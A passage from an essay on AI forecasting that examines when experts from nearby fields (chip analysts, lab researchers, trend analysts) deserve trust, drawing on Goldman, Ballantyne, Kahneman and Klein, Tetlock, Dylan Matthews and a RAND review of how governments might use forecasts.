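AI alone solved five of these ten, and people working with AI solved the other five. The share solved doesn't fall steadily as the grades rise, but the numbers are too small to conclude much. He also sees no pattern so far that would predict which kinds of problem AI will solve next. A forecaster can still use the grades to judge what it would mean if AI solved a particular problem.

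The same care helps in writing forecasting questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has compiled a list of about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, which vary greatly in importance. A forecast of how many AI will solve next year could come true even if AI solves only minor ones that few people had tried. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) introduces a set of 68 that Bloom selected as significant and that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. A forecast about that set would be more informative about AI's ability to do important mathematics, even if Bloom had no idea how many will be solved.

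## When expertise in a nearby field gives authority on AI forecasts

A mathematician like Bloom can judge which problems matter, while a good forecaster might estimate how many of them AI will solve without understanding any. Someone who knows neither mathematics nor forecasting has to decide how much to rely on each. Philosophers call a person an epistemic authority if others have good reason to adopt her judgement without checking it. Chip analysts and lab researchers often speak as authorities on AI's future because they are experts in a relevant field, but people usually leave out steps in the argument for believing them.

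### From expertise to authority

The full argument has four premises:

1. The person is an expert in some field, such as chip manufacturing.
2. Facts in that field bear on what AI systems will be able to do.
3. She has used those facts to beat a baseline on questions that someone has scored.
4. Her new forecast is of the same kind as those questions and looks about as far ahead.

People who cite an expert's forecast usually mention the expert's relevant knowledge but leave out their track record. Relevant knowledge is not enough. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial clearly had expertise relevant to whether beginners could do laboratory work, but their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'.

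Expertise in a nearby field can also turn out to be irrelevant to forecasting AI. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson misjudged how AI would develop, and in *On being wrong about AI* he describes its progress as "almost entirely empirical". If that is right, knowing many theorems about computation was little help in predicting whether larger models would work. He changed his mind when he saw the results, and took a job at OpenAI.

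Expertise matters because AI forecasters have short track records, and a good short record is more convincing when something explains it. With hundreds of scored questions, there would be little need to ask about expertise. Suppose a forecaster beats the baseline on eight of ten independent questions. If skilled forecasters beat it 70% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, this result is 5.3 times as likely for a skilled forecaster as for an unskilled one. A listener who initially thought that one forecaster in ten was skilled should now put the chance that this one is skilled at 37%. If she had started at 50%, because the forecaster knows something relevant that most people don't, she should now put it at 84%.

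### How a layperson can judge rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, other people's appraisals of the two (including their credentials), signs of a personal stake or bias, and their track records.

She may learn something from the arguments even if she can't follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. This test can also mislead her in AI, where much of the evidence is secret and a lab researcher may leave an objection unanswered because the answer is confidential.

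Credentials are less useful for judging who can forecast AI. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence that someone understands the field, but no university awards a degree in forecasting its progress. The closest equivalent is a high rank in a forecasting tournament, which is a track record rather than a credential.

The agreement of other experts counts only so far as they reached their views independently, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Their joint belief multiplies the odds of H by

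[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The first bracket is what X's belief is worth on its own. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, provided Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

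For example, suppose an expert X is twice as likely to believe a hypothesis H if it is true as if it is false. A listener who gave H a 50% chance should move to 67% on learning that X believes it. A second expert who is equally reliable and independent would take her to 80%, but twenty people who copied X would leave her at 67%. Each of the twenty is as accurate as X, so their individual track records would not reveal the copying. AI forecasters read the same papers and one another's posts, so ten who agree may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent forecasters.

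To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers can allow for that bias because they know its direction. Bias at frontier labs is harder to allow for, because the labs have commercial reasons to exaggerate progress and sometimes reasons to understate it.

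Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and gives the example of a predicted eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with special knowledge can judge the prediction, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. A layperson can therefore confirm an astronomer's knowledge without learning astronomy. He adds that luck is a poor explanation for a correct answer when the question has many possible answers, which is a reason to prefer numerical forecasts to yes-or-no ones.

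Forecasts of next year's AI fit this account fairly well, since their deadlines come soon. But an AI result is rarely as clear as an eclipse. People were still arguing about what Amodei's "90 percent of the code" meant after the deadline had passed, and a panel of specialists may have to decide whether AI's part in the Riemann proof counts. Unless the question has good resolution rules, a layperson needs an expert to judge whether the forecast was right.

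### Judging matters outside one's field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. What AI will be able to do next year is clearly such a question. Answering it requires knowledge of chip supply, training methods, statistics and the work that AI is learning to do, so by Ballantyne's standard almost everyone who forecasts AI is trespassing.

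Ballantyne thinks experts who trespass on another field should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence, and examines three. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Lab researchers would be using this defence if they dismissed forecasting as guesswork, but outsiders are badly placed to know whether it is true. Another is that evidence from one's own field settles the matter. A chip analyst would need this defence to infer capability from compute alone, but that inference fails for GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute.

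The last defence is that one's skills carry over to the new field. This is the argument for asking superforecasters about AI. Ballantyne reviews experiments on whether skills carry over. In one, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. In another, Brazilian children who did sums easily while selling food in the street couldn't do similar ones on paper. People also apply familiar methods where they make no sense. When pupils were asked the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three-quarters of them gave a number. A trend analyst who fits a doubling time to a saturated benchmark makes much the same mistake.

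A person can't tell by introspection whether her skills have carried over to a new field, so Ballantyne looks for a record of good judgement in that field. For example, a classical pianist who says he can play jazz should show it by playing some. By this test, superforecasters' skill carried over to AI only in part, since the AI experts did better on all four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

One problem with applying Ballantyne's account to AI forecasting is that no field has established authority over the subject. Pauling, by contrast, was trespassing on medicine, where doctors could run trials and show that he was wrong. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, and for AI nobody has a good answer. Machine-learning researchers, economists and professional forecasters could each accuse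 the others of trespassing.

Levy and Varley offer a more workable standard in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know whom to defer to and how. For example, a chip analyst defers in this way by asking training researchers how much of a company's compute goes to experiments.

She can also make her claim conditional, which Ballantyne allows. For example, she can defend the claim that if the company triples its training compute and its methods become 4.5 times as efficient, its effective compute will rise 13.5-fold. Her expertise covers the tripling, but she needs someone else to estimate the efficiency gain.

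### Doing a science and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a science, from interactional expertise, the ability only to discuss it well with those who contribute. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may follow their disputes closely but be unable to run their experiments.

Many people who follow AI closely have interactional expertise. They can explain why reinforcement learning helped with mathematics, but they have never trained a frontier model. Their good results in the AI Digest survey suggest that interactional expertise is enough for many forecasts a year ahead. Contributory expertise in a field that AI is entering can help surprisingly little. The highly skilled open-source developers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI was speeding them up.

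Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins stretches the concept too far by putting activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. Their objection also applies to AI, where someone who spends all year testing models and someone who interviews researchers for a podcast can both talk fluently about time horizons. A listener can't tell from the talk which of them would notice that a test had stopped working.

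Collins and Evans also had a different purpose in drawing the distinction. They wanted to know who should help settle technical questions that affect the public, such as what to do about radioactive fallout on sheep farms. Being able to judge the present state of a science helps with predicting where it will be next year, but predicting is a separate skill.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and were usually right. Another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed confident in his predictions even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Despite these different experiences, Kahneman and Klein found in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they agreed on most things about expert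 intuition. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which in practice requires prompt feedback. How confident the person feels is not a reliable guide.

A researcher who predicts the results of small training runs may meet both conditions. She sees the results within days and can make hundreds of predictions a year. Someone who predicts each year's best benchmark scores gets feedback once a year, on a handful of correlated questions, and nobody has had any feedback on when general AI will arrive. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. Ten AI questions a year for a decade would give a forecaster 100 outcomes, and the methods behind AI progress would change several times during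 that decade.

This account is about intuition, but many AI forecasts rest on arithmetic that anyone can check. The forecaster still has to use judgement to decide which years of a trend to extend. One study that Kahneman and Klein describe suggests she should write down her rule for doing so. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because the models were consistent. But a rule written in early 2024 would not have accounted for reasoning models, so a forecaster also needs to know when to abandon her rule.

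Researchers disagree about how pessimistic to be about expert judgement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is much more pessimistic, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. The 2022 tournament counts against a claim this strong, because both the experts and the superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

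Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, is the best-known evidence on the sceptical side. Specialists forecast hardly better in their own areas than well-informed people from other fields. People who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, and crude extrapolation beat them all. The 2022 tournament had similar results overall, but specialists did better than others on its AI questions. That may be because AI researchers sometimes know that a particular improvement is coming, as Steinhardt did when he noticed what Minerva and Chinchilla would score together. Specialists in politics probably get such advance notice less often.

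### Three forecasters and six claims

Suppose a chip analyst, a lab researcher and a trend analyst each predict how much the top score on Epoch's capabilities index will rise in 2027, and also predict that general AI will exist by 2036. Each is an expert in her own field. The table applies the other three premises to these invented cases as the evidence so far suggests.

| Claim | Does her field bear on it? | Has she beaten a baseline on scored questions? | Same kind and horizon? |
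|---|---|---|---|
| Chip analyst: up 25 points, because the leading company is tripling its training compute | Partly | Perhaps on chips, hardly tested on capabilities | No |
| Chip analyst: general AI by 2036 | As a limit on what is possible | No | No |
| Lab researcher: up at least 12 points, because her company's unreleased model already scores that high | Yes | Perhaps, in private | Yes, if her private forecasts were similar |
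| Lab researcher: general AI by 2036 | A little | No | No |
| Trend analyst: up 15 points, as in recent years | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Trend analyst: general AI by 2036 | A little | No | No |

A listener should probably believe the chip analyst about the tripling, which she can estimate from orders and data centres. But the 25 points depend on how well the company uses the chips, and chip analysts have little track record of predicting that.

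The lab researcher who reports an unreleased model's score is more a witness than a forecaster. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses, whose credibility a juror can judge by asking whether they were present, how well they could see, and whether they have a reason to lie. The researcher can be judged the same way, and she can be worth believing without ever having made a forecast. Even if her report is accurate, the company may not release the model during 2027, and Epoch's own tests may not match the score, since outside testers often get lower scores than developers do.

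The trend analyst has the best public evidence, but an expert ought to beat the baseline forecast that the trend will continue. If she only extends the line, she has no special authority, because her listeners can do the same. She gains some authority by knowing something the line doesn't show, such as which years to leave out or when the test has too few hard tasks left.

None of the three has a record that reaches to 2036, and good forecasts for 2027 would be very little evidence that their forecasts for 2036 are good. Measurement noise could hide the effect of an error in the doubling time after one year, but after ten years the effect would be enormous. If one trend analyst expects capability to double every four months and another every three, their forecasts for ten years ahead differ by a factor of 1,024. Even an analyst with the correct trend line would not know from it what level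 of capability amounts to general AI. This is consistent with the finding from the 2022 tournament that short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-run risk.

The arguments behind the 2036 claims may still be worth hearing. The chip analyst could say with some authority that enough chips will exist if general AI needs no more than a certain amount of compute. But listeners would have to judge the rest of the argument themselves, because none of the three has shown that she is reliable on such questions.

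### Whether early believers have earned wider trust

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote an article for Vox worrying that they were wasting a promising movement on a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says that he was plainly wrong and now trusts that community much more.

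By his account, he made the mistake because he reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers would be preparing for it. In Goldman's terms, he was relying on the agreement of other experts. But most of those institutions had hardly looked at the question, so their silence was weak evidence.

Matthews also cites predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, made at the end of 2024. He calls them very accurate, except that they underestimated revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion, which would make the projection 20% to 26% too low, but still much closer than most people would have come. Because Aschenbrenner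 was forecasting spending, his projection is weak evidence of how well he judges capabilities.

One objection is that Matthews chose the group after seeing who was right. Suppose that in 2015 there were twenty small communities, each convinced that a different technology would remake the world, and each with a 10% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one would now seem to have predicted the future is 88%. Matthews himself says this sort of speculation went badly wrong for the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions, including Ray Kurzweil's, in 2022 and finding that both the predictions and the reasoning were generally wrong.

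Later forecasts by members of the group are a partial answer, since hindsight about 2015 can't explain success in 2025. But Matthews also chose Cotra and Wildeford after their results were known. A fairer test would score everyone who shared the view. The AI Digest survey came close, and its respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the AI research benchmarks than those who expected it later. So there is good evidence for trusting the one-year forecasts of people who follow AI closely, but little for giving extra weight to those who expect the most from AI.

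Matthews's example has one advantage over the annual surveys, because the early believers were right over eleven years and a claim about 2036 needs support from a record of about that length. But their success was a single, vague outcome. He says they shared an openness to the idea that AI might prove hugely important and improve quickly, though they disagreed then, and still disagree, about how dangerous it is. A person can be right to take a possibility seriously without being especially able to predict when it will happen.

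When Matthews hears a forecast of 30% annual economic growth, he is still extremely sceptical, but he no longer dismisses it outright. He doesn't go so far as to treat the forecaster as an authority. He also discloses that he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long taken this community's concerns seriously, so he has an interest in its reputation.

Narayanan and colleagues would give AI forecasts much less weight. They think "capability" depends so much on how it is measured that, in late 2024, reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, let alone whether it would slow later. They also think capability is only very weakly linked to usefulness. A food-delivery app that works 80% of the time is capable of ordering dinner, but nobody would rely on it. If they are right, a government concerned with jobs or growth could have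 a perfect forecast of next year's benchmark scores and still not know what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued separately that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no comparable past events to count, no tested theory to calculate from, and no way to show that they are good at such questions. This nearly amounts to saying that nobody can have the track record the argument from expertise needs. The objection is hard to answer for extinction or general AI, but much less convincing for the next year or two, where forecasters have short track records. Narayanan and his colleagues have the start of one themselves, since their 2024 essay correctly predicted rapid gains from reasoning models.

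Ignoring forecasts doesn't free a government from making one, either. If it prepares only for slow progress, it is betting on slow progress.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for AGI as they plan for a possible war over Taiwan, without first deciding whose forecast is right. Planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible and would be terrible, even if experts don't agree on its probability. For AI, governments would choose several futures, including one in which AGI comes soon, and work out a response to each.

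This works well when the disagreement wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a plan costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if some AI capability arrives next year. The plan is worth its cost if the probability is above 5% ($10 million divided by $200 million). If one forecaster says 10% and another says 40%, the government can go ahead without choosing between them. But if they say 2% and 10%, it has to decide which to believe, or pay for more evidence. Planners also need some view of the probabilities to decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for.

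Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to help with decisions more directly. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to a minister unless she also knows how much a given policy would change that chance. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would differ under various levels of investment or diplomatic agreements. These are harder to score, because only one of the policies will happen. Even with identical forecasts, two decision-makers may reasonably choose differently if they have different aims or risk tolerances.

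Most of the other recommendations would produce better evidence about whom to believe. RAND calls for critics to stress-test influential models of AI progress and compare the models' predictions with results, and for forecasting institutions independent of the organisations they make predictions about. It also wants outside bodies to keep building new tests as old ones become less useful, and labs to track how much of their own research AI is doing.

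Finally, RAND advises governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to what happens in the labour market. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments drop the assumption that AGI is far off if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or more than half of AI research is automated.

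The second of these may already be in dispute. OpenAI's agents account for about three-quarters of the working hours in its research organisation, which would meet the trigger if it counted hours, but people still have to step in on many of the longer tasks. A government that adopts such a trigger needs to write it as carefully as a forecasting question, with a source and a rule for settling it, or its officials will spend the critical months arguing about whether the trigger has been met.
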